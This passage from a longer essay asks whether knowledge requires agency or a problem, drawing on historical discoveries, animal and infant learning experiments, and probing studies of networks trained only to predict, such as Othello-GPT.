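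### Becquerel's drawer

Late in 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, which pass through flesh and thin metal. They seemed to be connected with the glow where cathode rays struck the glass of his tube. Henri Becquerel, an expert on phosphorescent minerals, wondered whether these minerals, which glow after exposure to light, give off similar rays. As he reported in *On the rays emitted by phosphorescence*, he wrapped a photographic plate in thick black paper, laid a crust of uranium salt on top, and left it in the sun for several hours. When he developed the plate, it showed the outline of the crust.

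Becquerel prepared more plates on 26 and 27 February 1896, but there was little sun, so he put them in a drawer with the uranium still in place. He developed them anyway on 1 March, expecting very weak images, and found strong ones. He at once suspected that the action continued in darkness, so he shut fresh plates and uranium in boxes. After five hours, these plates also showed images of the uranium crusts. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* points out that the first plates proved little by themselves, because they had received some daylight and had spent days beside the uranium. The discovery also required the controlled experiment in the dark.

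Becquerel's problem was therefore whether phosphorescent minerals emit penetrating rays. He did not ask what uranium does in the dark until he saw the plates. If Popper meant that an observer must already have the problem her observation turns out to bear on, Becquerel is a counterexample. If any problem will do, Becquerel had one, but it mainly explains why there was uranium on the plates. He noticed something odd because he expected the images to be weak. A photographer who kept wrapped plates beside a lump of uranium ore would also notice that they had fogged, because he expects unused plates to be clear. He would want clear plates, but he need not have been asking a question.

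The same problem misled other researchers. Several reported penetrating rays from phosphorescent compounds of calcium and zinc, but according to Le Moyne College nobody could reproduce their results, since those elements aren't radioactive. Becquerel first suggested that the rays were an invisible phosphorescence that lasted much longer than the visible glow, though he added that his experiments did not establish this. After further experiments, he concluded that the rays were independent of luminescence, as Badash (1996) recounts in *The Discovery of Radioactivity*. Radvanyi and Villain (2017), in *The discovery of radioactivity*, credit Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy with essentially working out what radioactivity is.

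According to the American Physical Society article *March 1, 1896*, the photographer Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had made the same accidental observation with uranium compounds some forty years earlier. He described it to the French Academy in 1858. Nobody knew about X-rays then, so a follower of Popper could plausibly say that there was no problem to make the observation worth pursuing. But Niépce still made the observation, so the problem seems to have mattered more to what people did with it than to whether it was made.

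### An antenna that was too warm

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Labs in New Jersey, wanted to measure faint radio waves from the outskirts of our galaxy. They had a large horn-shaped antenna that the company's engineers had built for satellite communication. First they needed to know how much noise the antenna itself produced, so they tuned it to a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, at which they expected almost nothing from the galaxy. Radio engineers express noise as a temperature. With the antenna pointing straight up, the reading was 6.7 degrees above absolute zero. They attributed 2.3 degrees to the atmosphere, 0.8 to losses in the antenna and at most 0.1 to the ground, which left

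$$6.7 - 2.3 - 0.8 - 0.1 = 3.5$$

The uncertainty was about one degree, so Penzias and Wilson couldn't dismiss the remainder as measurement error. It was the same in every direction and every season. They pointed the antenna at New York, taped over its joints, and removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings, but none of this made much difference. Then Penzias heard about Robert Dicke's group at nearby Princeton, which thought the universe might be full of radiation left over from a hot early stage and was building a receiver to look for it. The two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson reported only an "excess antenna temperature" and left the cosmological explanation to Dicke's group.

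The expected value here was a sum, and without it nobody could have told that 6.7 degrees was too high. Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, had measured about three degrees more than expected with the same antenna in 1961, but his estimates were so uncertain that the excess could have been an error. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar had calculated from starlight that cyanogen molecules in space had a temperature of about 2.3 degrees. Nobody had expected a different figure, and astronomers realised only after 1965 that the background radiation was warming the molecules.

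Popper was therefore right that an anomaly depends on an expectation. His claim that a problem is also needed is harder to defend. Penzias and Wilson had a practical problem, which was to find out how noisy their antenna was, but they weren't asking about the early universe. Dicke's group was asking about it but had no data yet. The discovery needed both the data and the question, but they didn't have to come from the same person.

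A system can have an expectation of this kind without wanting anything. A strong image after a cloudy week could have surprised a passive predictor, in the limited sense that it had given the image a very low probability. But the predictor could not have put a fresh plate in a dark box or taped over the joints of an antenna, and both discoveries relied on such interventions to rule out ordinary explanations.

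### Experiments without a theory to test

In 1997 the historian Friedrich Steinle described experiments that do not test any theory, which he called exploratory experimentation. He took several of his examples from early research on electricity. The experimenter systematically varies many conditions to find which ones an effect depends on, and looks for rules that connect them. Steinle found that scientists tend to work this way when they have no trusted theory of the subject.

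One of his examples is Charles Dufay, a French chemist who in the 1730s rubbed nearly every material he could get, warming or drying it if necessary. He found that rubbing could make almost anything electric, except metals and things too soft or wet to rub. He also knew that a rubbed glass tube attracts gold leaf until the leaf touches it, and then repels it. He assumed that electrified bodies always repel each other. But when he held a rubbed piece of copal, a resin, near a leaf that the glass was repelling, the leaf flew towards the copal. Dufay concluded that there are two kinds of electricity, one typical of glass and the other of resin. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract.

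If Dufay had recorded only whether each body was electrified, he could have experimented for years without finding the rule, because two electrified bodies sometimes attract and sometimes repel each other. Popper's machine for predicting coloured counters would have the same difficulty if its makers set it to register the wrong feature.

In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current moves a compass needle. André-Marie Ampère tried the needle in many positions around the wire, but the earth's magnetism was also acting on it. To separate the two effects, he had to change his apparatus rather than his categories. He mounted a needle so that the earth's magnetism couldn't turn it, and found that it settled at right angles to the current.

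Researchers doing such work still have a question, although a very broad one. They want to find out what an effect depends on and to find concepts in which to state the answer. Steinle's cases therefore count more against Popper's view that scientists begin with a bold guess and try to refute it than against his view that they need a problem. Dufay did have a guess that the copal refuted, but he had already learned a lot by rubbing things without one. He also had to decide what to vary. He didn't try rubbing amber on different days of the week, presumably because he assumed the day made no difference.

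A machine could do much of the varying, and its designer could supply the aim. It might even find the two electricities if its makers let it sort bodies into groups they had not named in advance. It is less clear that it would sort bodies into groups at all if its makers hadn't thought of doing so.

### The gorilla in the data

Scientists may even see more when they have no hypothesis. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) argued that testing a hypothesis can blind people to other things in their data. They modelled their experiment on a famous one in which about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk into the game.

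Yanai and Lercher ran their version with students on a statistics course in Düsseldorf. They made up the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people so that a plot of one against the other showed a gorilla waving. They asked some students to test three hypotheses, for instance that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and to say what else they could conclude. They asked the others only what they concluded. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* gives the results for 33 students.

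| | Found the gorilla | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Had hypotheses to test | 5 | 14 |
| Had none | 9 | 5 |

Only 26% of the students with a hypothesis found the gorilla, compared with 64% of those without one. Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but this is a ratio of odds, which were 9 to 5 without a hypothesis and 5 to 14 with one. The probability was only about 2.4 times as high.

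If hypotheses made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 3.4% of the time. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the results for Bayesian Spectacles and calculated that the data are about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people less likely to notice the gorilla as if it has no effect. They considered this modest evidence and warned that the effect could be huge or tiny.

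The groups differed in more than whether they had hypotheses. The blog post *Your AI can’t see gorillas* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which told the students without hypotheses to "Examine the data appropriately!" and asked what they noticed, while the other students had to choose statistical tests and calculate the results. The students with hypotheses had more work to do and less encouragement to explore the data. The post also says that 164 students received the assignment. If that is right, the published comparison covers only a fifth of them, and that fifth may not have been typical.

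Some students probably missed the gorilla because they never plotted the data. But a task can keep people from noticing a shape even when they are looking straight at it. In *Jurassic Mark* (2021), participants made a judgement about scatterplots, one of which contained a dinosaur. When the plots were visible for one second, 14 of 15 participants missed the dinosaur, and 11 of 18 missed it when they had two and a half seconds.

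Having no hypothesis isn't sufficient either. The blogger gave the open-ended question to two chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither had a hypothesis to distract it, yet both plotted the data and then reported averages and other statistics without mentioning a gorilla. This was one informal test, and developers have long since replaced both models.

### Whether exploring requires a hypothesis

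Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, replied that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. Even a fishing expedition requires choosing a net, which implies a guess about what there is to catch. They count hunches, expectations and statistical tools as "proto-hypotheses". They also objected that finding a gorilla is nothing like making a discovery, because everybody recognises a gorilla, and a meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing relevant to meteorology.

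In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) objected that this definition turns every mental activity into a hypothesis. By "hypothesis" they meant an idea that someone sets out to test, and they had already said that an explorer needs background knowledge to recognise a pattern as surprising. The gorilla only showed whether students had plotted their data, which is worth doing because a plot can also reveal clusters and outliers.

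Their definition is better here. If a statistical tool embodies a hypothesis, then so do the slots of a coin-sorting machine and the architecture of a neural network. Felin and colleagues would then be right that every learner needs a hypothesis, but a passive predictor would have one too. What they call a proto-hypothesis is often just an inductive bias, which a learner can have without asking any questions.

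The two sides also disagreed about an example from heart research. In 1979 Hilary Brown, Dario DiFrancesco and Susan Noble measured an electric current in heart tissue that behaved so oddly that they called it "funny". Yanai and Lercher argued that the oddness came from the data and had not been part of any hypothesis. Their critics included Susan Noble's husband Denis, who worked on the same subject. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues answered that the team had been extending a 1975 model of the heart's rhythm. The current matched the model in most respects, but did not reverse direction as the voltage became more negative. Many other currents don't reverse either, so this one was funny only in light of the model. Both points can be true, because the model led the team to expect a reversal and its absence raised a new question.

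### A search through the genome

In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, predicted that huge datasets would make the scientific method obsolete, because correlations would be enough. Genome-wide association studies are among the best evidence for something like his view. Researchers compare the genomes of people with and without a disease at a very large number of places, without guessing beforehand which genes are involved.

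In an early success published in 2005, Robert Klein, Josephine Hoh and colleagues compared more than 100,000 genetic variants in 96 people with age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and 50 people without it. The search led them to the gene for complement factor H, an immune system protein. People with two copies of the risky version were about seven times as likely to have the disease.

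The researchers did not need to suspect this gene, but people had made many choices before the results came in. Doctors had defined the disease and graded photographs of the participants' eyes. The researchers picked patients with serious disease and healthy people with very few of the deposits that accompany it, so that the groups would differ sharply. They also restricted the study to people of European descent. The company that made the genetic chips had selected the variants, most of them common, so the study could easily have missed a rare one. If the researchers had accepted any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance, 100,000 tests would have produced about 5,000 false alarms, so they divided 5% by the number of tests and required a probability below about one in two million.

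The computer that compared the groups made none of these choices. It would have done the same calculation if someone had split the participants alphabetically by surname.

Two other teams reported the same gene in the same issue of *Science* after concentrating on a part of chromosome 1 that family studies had already linked to the disease. A hypothesis about where to look was therefore useful but unnecessary. All three teams still needed a question (which variants are associated with the disease) and a way to tell who had it.

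Felin and colleagues point out that most associations found in this way are weak and don't identify causes. In the case of the heart, they say, the association score would be only around 15% even where the causal role of the funny current was as high as 80%. This is a good reason not to stop at correlations, but it doesn't prove that the researchers needed a causal hypothesis before collecting the data.

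### What case histories cannot show

Historians mostly write about accidents that somebody followed up. If a chemist found a fogged photographic plate and threw it away, we are unlikely to hear about it, so we can't tell how often people notice an anomaly without having a question that makes it matter. Published papers, by contrast, understate how much research is done without a hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher say that many projects begin as fishing expeditions, or become them when the original hypothesis fails, but that scientists present them as tests of a hypothesis because editors and reviewers prefer such stories.

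Every case also involves a human investigator with interests. Becquerel expected weak images because he had spent years studying phosphorescence, presumably because it interested him. His expectation alone would have made the strong images surprising, but we can't tell from this case whether someone could have acquired it without caring about phosphorescence or anything else.

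## Experiments with animals and people who learn without acting

Nobody can rerun the discovery of radioactivity without Becquerel's interest in phosphorescence, but psychologists can deliberately remove some kinds of agency in experiments. They can stop an animal or a person from moving, offer no reward, or choose what the subject sees, and then test what the subject has learned.

### A kitten that walked and a kitten that rode

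The American psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known of these experiments in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in darkness until they were between eight and twelve weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and walked around. Bars and chains transmitted its movements to a small gondola that carried the other kitten, so when the first turned left or moved forward, so did the second. Both therefore received much the same visual input, but only the first produced it by walking.

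After an average of about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens could do things that the carried ones couldn't, such as stretching out their paws when lowered towards a table. Held and Hein then tested both on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. They put each kitten on a board across the middle 12 times. The walking kittens climbed down on the shallow side every time, while the carried kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one.

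The carried kittens also avoided the deep side after Held and Hein let them run about in a lit room for 48 hours. They may have learned to see depth in those two days, or they may have been able to see it all along and learned only how to move in response to it. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, describe the second possibility as an objection to drawing strong conclusions about perception from this experiment. It is hard to rule out because every test required the kitten to move.

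In 1970 Hein and his colleagues tested whether riding in the gondola had made kittens reluctant to walk. They let each kitten walk with only one eye open, and at other times carried it with only the other eye open. The kittens later avoided the cliff when using the first eye but not when using the second. A kitten that was generally reluctant to walk would have failed with both. However, a kitten might also look around less carefully while being carried, so the difference between the eyes could come from attention as well as from walking.

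Richard Walk, who helped invent the visual cliff, tested the role of attention with colleagues in 1988. Some kittens sat in a cart that didn't move, facing a track with toy cars racing round it. Others could make their cart move by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group could walk, but both learned to tell the cliff's shallow side from its deep side. Kittens that spent as long in the light but had less to interest them didn't learn to do this. Walk and colleagues concluded that kittens need to pay attention to changes in what they see, but don't need to produce those changes by walking.

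This is good evidence against the claim that only walking can teach a kitten to see depth, but weaker evidence that a kitten can learn without acting, since the second group controlled their carts. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that even the kittens watching the toy cars could move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how those movements changed what they saw. These kittens also selected data when they followed a car across the track, presumably because they found it interesting, so Walk and colleagues still left them some agency when they replaced locomotion with attention.

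More recent experiments have also held the head still. In one study, two mice each ran on a ball in front of a screen. The first mouse's running changed the picture on both screens, so the second mouse saw the same scenes but had no control over them. Brain recordings suggested that visual processing did not develop normally in mice without control. But such a mouse might run forward and see the scene go backwards, or stand still and see it rush past. Froese and Ortiz-Garin therefore object that the mouse's movements had no regular relation to what it saw, and that this alone could explain the result.

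### Being moved by someone else

Held also studied adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. At first they reached for things in the wrong place. They gradually corrected the error if they moved their own hands while watching them through the prisms, but not if an experimenter moved their hands for them. They also adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Driving the wheelchair themselves didn't help either, so control over their movement was not enough. Held and his colleague Mikaelian concluded that people have to practise the particular skill they are adapting, which in this case was walking.

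Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several found as much adaptation with passive movement as with active movement, and some found it in people who hadn't moved at all. Someone who sees her hand to the left of where she feels it can detect the discrepancy even if she didn't move the hand herself. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that self-produced movement helped people adapt but wasn't essential. Irving Rock had argued in 1966 that it matters "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered".

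Babies who can't yet crawl are surprisingly unafraid of heights, and driving a small powered cart seems to change that. Those randomly assigned to drive one became more wary of heights than the others and responded more to visual signs that they were moving. But the cart gave them both control and new things to see, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects the way Held and Hein tried to.

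To isolate agency, Froese and Ortiz-Garin needed two people to make the same movements and receive the same sensations while only one was in control. They tested 35 pairs of blindfolded adults, who sat on opposite sides of a box. Each held a device that measures the distance to an object and vibrates at a strength that depends on that distance. A wooden bar joined the two devices. One person slid the bar from side to side for five seconds, while the other rested a hand on the second device and let it move. Both then said which of two objects was wider, one being 5 centimetres wide and the other 8.

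Participants got about 70% right, and there was no evidence that the person in control did better. If perception consisted in controlling one's movements, we might have expected a difference. But several participants said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving anything in space. One could, for example, compare how long the vibration lasted. The participants were also adults who had handled objects all their lives, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned to perceive width without ever moving their own hands.

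### Seeing while paralysed

Anaesthetists can prevent more movement than a gondola does by using drugs that paralyse every voluntary muscle, including those that turn the eyes. A machine then has to breathe for the patient. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely without putting him to sleep. He remained conscious throughout and could later describe what had happened. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, researchers paralysed three fully conscious people and measured how short of breath they felt as carbon dioxide built up.

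In *Consciousness* (2010), Aizawa uses reports like these against the sensorimotor theory that Noë developed with O'Regan. If seeing is an activity of exploring the world, as Noë has claimed, a person who can't move at all should not be able to see. In *Is perceiving bodily action?* (2019), Aizawa argues that supporters of this view have not taken paralysis seriously enough.

Noë has replied that neither he nor O'Regan thinks action is necessary for experience. On their view, a person must implicitly know how her sensations would change if she moved. Aizawa finds passages in Noë's work that support both this weaker claim and the stronger claim that action is necessary, and suggests that Noë has argued more fully for the weaker one. The experience of the paralysed volunteers seems to refute the stronger claim, but it can't refute the weaker one, because they had moved their eyes and limbs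 for decades before they received the drug and had plenty of time to acquire the knowledge Noë has in mind. Their experience is evidence about people who can already perceive, while Held's experiment with kittens was meant to provide evidence about how that ability is acquired.

Paralysis also doesn't stop a person from trying to move. The vision researcher Leonard Matin studied people whose eye muscles had been weakened by curare, a paralysing poison. In a lit room everything looked normal to them, but when only a small target at eye level stayed lit, it seemed to sink slowly to the floor. In 1976 a fully paralysed man reported that even a well-lit scene seemed to shift when he tried to look to one side. The brain apparently uses its commands to the eyes as evidence about where things are, most noticeably when it has little other evidence. So someone who can't move may still perceive partly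 through attempted actions.

She can also listen to one voice rather than another and wonder when the drug will wear off, though nobody watching would know. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024), in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, note that researchers have rarely studied what this condition is like, although patients sometimes wake up in it during surgery. According to the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, one drug gave their volunteers a feeling of "profound heaviness". The volunteers were awake enough to answer questions with hand signals, but a monitor that estimates consciousness from electrical activity in the head gave readings typical of anaesthetised patients.

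### A maze with no food in it

The kittens and the volunteers had lost control over their movements, but in 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik took away the reward instead. Many psychologists at the time thought that an animal learns an action because something good follows it. Tolman and Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it every day from the eleventh on.

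On the twelfth day, the third group's errors fell at once to about the level of the rats that had been finding food all along. If reward were necessary for learning, the third group should have begun to improve slowly that day, as the first group had at the start. These rats must already have learned a good deal about the maze, but they had no reason to use that knowledge until there was food at the end. Tolman called this latent learning.

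The experiment is strong evidence that an animal can learn where things are without a reward for learning it. The unfed rats were arguably rewarded a little, since the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, but all the groups got this reward, and it didn't make the unfed rats run accurately. The experiment is much weaker evidence about passive learning, because the rats walked through the maze themselves and chose which way to turn. Rats also tend to explore unfamiliar places without any encouragement, so Tolman and Honzik's rats were still curious even without food.

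In 1956 Harold McNamara and colleagues wheeled rats in a basket through a simple T-shaped maze to the side with food. When these rats later had to walk, they chose the correct side about as often as rats that had walked from the beginning, provided they could see landmarks outside the maze. With few landmarks, the rats carried in the basket did badly. Walking may have provided information about the turns that a rat does not need when it can see where it is.

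### Two minutes of nonsense words

A baby listening to speech can't choose what she hears and gets no food for hearing it. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) took advantage of this to find out how babies might begin to separate words, since speakers don't usually pause between them. They had a speech synthesiser repeat four invented words, such as "pabiku" and "tibudo", in random order for two minutes. There were no pauses or changes of pitch to mark where one word ended and the next began, so the only clue was how often one syllable followed another. This is the transition probability:

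$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of times } x \text{ is followed by } y}{\text{number of times } x \text{ occurs}}$$

Each word occurred 45 times. "Bi" followed "pa" all 45 times, so its probability was 1. No word occurred twice in a row, so the syllable after "ku" was always the first syllable of one of the other three words. Each of those syllables followed "ku" about 15 times, so its probability was about 15 ÷ 45, or 0.33. A listener sensitive to this drop could work out that a word ends after "ku".

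Saffran, Aslin and Newport then played single items to 24 eight-month-old babies through a loudspeaker, playing each item for as long as the baby kept looking towards the loudspeaker. Some items were words from the recording, and others were part-words like "tudaro", which joins the end of "golatu" to the beginning of "daropi". The babies had heard both, but they listened to the part-words for longer, an average of 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for the words. Babies of this age often prefer what is less familiar, so these babies had apparently begun to treat the words as units.

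The difference could have arisen simply because the babies remembered common strings of three syllables, without noticing which syllables predict which. They had heard each word 45 times but each part-word only about 15 times, since "golatu" came before "daropi" only about a third of the time. In 1998 the same researchers made two of the words more common than the others, so that they could compare words and part-words that the babies had heard equally often, and the babies still told them apart.

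The babies were closer to a passive predictor than the kittens were. They heard a sequence they couldn't influence and learned something about what tends to come next. They learned very little, because they could recognize "pabiku" as a unit but had no way of finding out what it meant. They also had some control during the test, since each item stopped when they looked away.

Saffran and colleagues reported in 1997 that people can learn in this way even when they are busy with something else. They asked adults and six- and seven-year-olds to draw pictures on a computer while a similar recording played, and didn't tell them to listen. After 21 minutes, both groups chose the words over unfamiliar strings about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, which added another 21 minutes the next day, adults chose the words 73% of the time and children 68%.

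More demanding tasks interfere with the learning. Juan Toro, Scott Sinnett and Salvador Soto-Faraco reported in 2005 that adults who simply listened to a stream of invented words could pick them out afterwards. Adults did much worse if they had to watch for repetitions in a rapid series of pictures, or even if they had to listen for changes of pitch in the speech itself. In the same year Nicholas Turk-Browne and colleagues found something similar with shapes. They mixed a red series with a green series, and people who attended to one colour learned the order of the shapes in that colour but not in the other.

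These findings limit what passive exposure can teach, but they don't imply that a learner needs an interest in the material. The people who simply listened had no task involving the words, yet they learned more than those who had a definite task, because that task directed their attention elsewhere. This result doesn't fit Popper's view that an observer needs a definite task.

### Motion that nobody noticed

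Takeo Watanabe, José Náñez and Yuka Sasaki (2001) tested whether people could learn from something they didn't notice. Participants identified letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved in the background. Only 5% of the dots moved in the same direction at any moment and the rest moved at random, so the common direction was too faint to detect. After many days, the participants had become better at identifying slightly stronger motion in that direction, although it had nothing to do with their task and they had not been aware of it.

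In 2003 Aaron Seitz and Watanabe tested whether mere exposure was enough for learning, as it had seemed to be. They showed participants faint motion in four directions equally often, but one direction always coincided with the letters that participants had to report. Participants improved only on that direction. The researchers suggested that succeeding at a task releases a signal in the brain that strengthens the response to whatever is present at the time, relevant or not.

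So the participants had no interest in the motion, but their interest in the letters affected what they learned about it. The signal would work equally well if the coincidence had no purpose, and here it had none for the participants. In Popper's terms, they learned about the motion because they had a problem, which concerned the letters.

Attention can even hinder this kind of learning. Yoshiaki Tsushima, Seitz and Watanabe (2008) found that people learned from irrelevant motion when it was weak but not when it was obvious. They proposed that people suppress distractions they can detect but not those too faint to detect. So someone who wants to learn only what matters to her task may learn something irrelevant because she doesn't notice it.

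### Choosing examples and receiving them

In all these experiments, someone other than the learner decided what the learner would see. To find out how choosing affects learning, Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis (2014) asked people to learn to sort circles into two categories. The circles varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn across them. One group designed their own examples, and a computer told them the category of each. A second group saw examples the computer had generated. Each person in a third group saw the examples that one member of the first group had designed, in the same order. Psychologists call people in this third group yoked learners because they get the same information as their partners but don't choose it.

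When the category depended on only one feature, such as the size of the circle, people who chose their own examples learned better than either of the other groups. The yoked learners did worse than their partners even though they had exactly the same examples. Computer scientists would expect chosen examples to be more informative, but that can't explain this difference.

Markant and Gureckis attributed the difference to the hypotheses people were testing, since an example that is useful for testing one person's hypothesis may be a poor test of another's. Suppose a woman is trying to find out which parcels a courier charges extra for. She suspects that the charge depends on weight, so she asks about two parcels of the same length, weighing 1.9 and 2.1 kilograms. Her yoked partner suspects that it depends on length. He can't test that idea with parcels of the same length, so he learns nothing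 from them until he thinks of weight.

When the category depended on a combination of size and angle that is hard to put into words, people who chose their own examples no longer learned better than the others, probably because they kept testing simple rules that were wrong. Choosing examples helps a learner who is considering the right sort of hypothesis, but a learner considering the wrong sort may keep choosing examples that don't reveal the mistake.

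Choosing can help people learn even when it gives them no extra information. In a 2015 experiment by Vishnu Murty, Sarah DuBrow and Lila Davachi, people pressed a button to remove one of two covers and reveal a hidden object. Sometimes they chose the cover, and sometimes the computer told them which one to remove. The experimenters had decided beforehand which object would appear, so the choice didn't affect what people saw, but they remembered more of the objects when they had chosen. Apparently we learn better when we feel in control. This is a fact about human motivation, so it may not apply to a system without feelings.

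### Causes and interventions

Learners can also change the world instead of only choosing what to look at. Mark Steyvers, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) studied what people gain from doing so. They told participants that some aliens could read other aliens' minds and showed them what three aliens were thinking on various occasions. Participants had to work out who was reading whose mind. They did somewhat better than chance from observation alone, and improved substantially once they could put a thought into one alien's head and see which of the others had it too.

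David Lagnado and Steven Sloman (2004) found that intervening gave a similar advantage to people who had to identify a causal chain, in which one thing affects a second and the second affects a third. Two of their experiments ruled out the explanation that the interveners simply had better information, even though, mathematically, an intervention can distinguish causal structures that produce identical observations. Their fourth experiment supported a different explanation, that people treat whatever changes just after they act as an effect of what they did.

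This habit is useful for anyone who wants to know what a switch does, but it relies on timing rather than any special insight from acting. It can also mislead. A man who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing just before the lights were going to change anyway will probably think he changed them.

A yoked learner can receive the results of someone else's interventions as well as someone else's examples. David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir (2006) found that people learned causal structures better from interventions they chose themselves than from records of another learner's interventions or from interventions they were told to carry out, so choosing an intervention mattered more than carrying it out. When Sobel and Kushnir arranged the interventions so that the reasoning behind them was easier to see, the people who only watched did better.

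People thus seem to learn more from an experiment if they know what question it was meant to answer. But they don't need to have come up with the question themselves. A student who reads why a chemist added the acid before heating the mixture may learn more from that experiment than from one of her own that she doesn't understand.

### Needs that remain

Testing people while they sleep reduces their involvement further. In 2022 Ana Fló and colleagues played a stream of invented words to sleeping newborns and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The babies' responses reflected the transition probabilities between syllables, although they seemed to retain only the first syllable of each word. They had no task, could not look towards or away from the loudspeaker, and presumably had no question in mind. This kind of learning may therefore not need wakeful attention, even though diverting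 an adult's attention can interfere with it.

But a sleeping baby has inherited, from ancestors who needed to respond to voices, a nervous system that responds to them readily. Her needs can also affect what she learns, even when she doesn't know there is anything to learn. In 2009 Seitz, Dongho Kim and Watanabe asked adults to go without food and water for five hours, then gave them drops of water through a tube while showing striped patterns to one eye. They flashed bright shapes into the other eye to keep the adults from being aware of the stripes. The adults had no task. They later became better at recognising the stripes shown with water, but not those shown without it.

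Giving the participants a drink beforehand would have made the water less rewarding, but they would still have had needs. Tolman's rats were hungry even when the maze contained no food, and the kittens may have watched the toy cars for the same reasons that kittens chase things. An experimenter can make sure that an animal has no interest in what it is about to learn, but can't raise an animal that has never had an interest in anything, because every animal has to eat to survive.

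## Experiments on networks trained only to predict

A network trained only to predict data is closer than any animal to a learner without interests. It has no body to maintain, natural selection hasn't shaped its expectations, and its parameters are usually random before training. Experimenters also know exactly what data it received, can retrain the same design on different data, and can read every number it computes. They can't remove the agency of the people who supplied the design and the data, so these experiments test only the strong form of the thesis that knowledge requires agency.

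Most of the experiments test whether a network has a world model. A network could have one without having knowledge, but if a pure predictor couldn't acquire even a world model, the strong form would be easy to defend.

### Probes and edits

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from that activity. For example, to find out whether a network that predicts chess moves represents the white queen's position, researchers could record the network's activity and the queen's square during thousands of games. They would then train the probe on most of these records and test it on the rest.

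A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, which could be present in its activations without affecting its predictions. A powerful probe might also compute the queen's position from traces of the moves. Researchers therefore try the same kind of probe on an untrained network. If it does almost as well there, training can't have contributed much to the probe's success.

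Researchers can also edit the network's activity so that the probe's output places the queen on a different square. If the network then predicts moves that would be legal from that square, its representation of the queen must affect its predictions. This is an intervention in the same sense as holding a lamp on, but the researchers carry it out, and only after the network has finished learning.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

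In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, and a list of moves doesn't include the discs' current colours.

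The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate which squares were next to each other. A program had produced 20 million games by picking legal moves at random, so the moves followed no strategy for winning.

In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing the training games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without any games that began with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

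A simple probe got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than it did on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer but about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so its extra complexity alone doesn't explain its accuracy. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported that a simple probe does well if it is trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white as in the earlier work. This distinction suits the network's task, since the same disc can make a move legal for one player and not for the other.

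Li and colleagues then edited the activity to change one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for those boards.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that the features they learned were similar.

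This is strong evidence that a system can acquire a model of a small world just by predicting, without choosing its data or trying to win. But Othello is an easy case because the moves fully determine the board and a program picked them at random, so the records resemble the results of a huge number of experiments carried out for no purpose.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that the usual tests are too easy to pass. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

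Researchers trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each record contained a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of directions such as "north, east, east". One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower or faster than usual, and a third from random walks.

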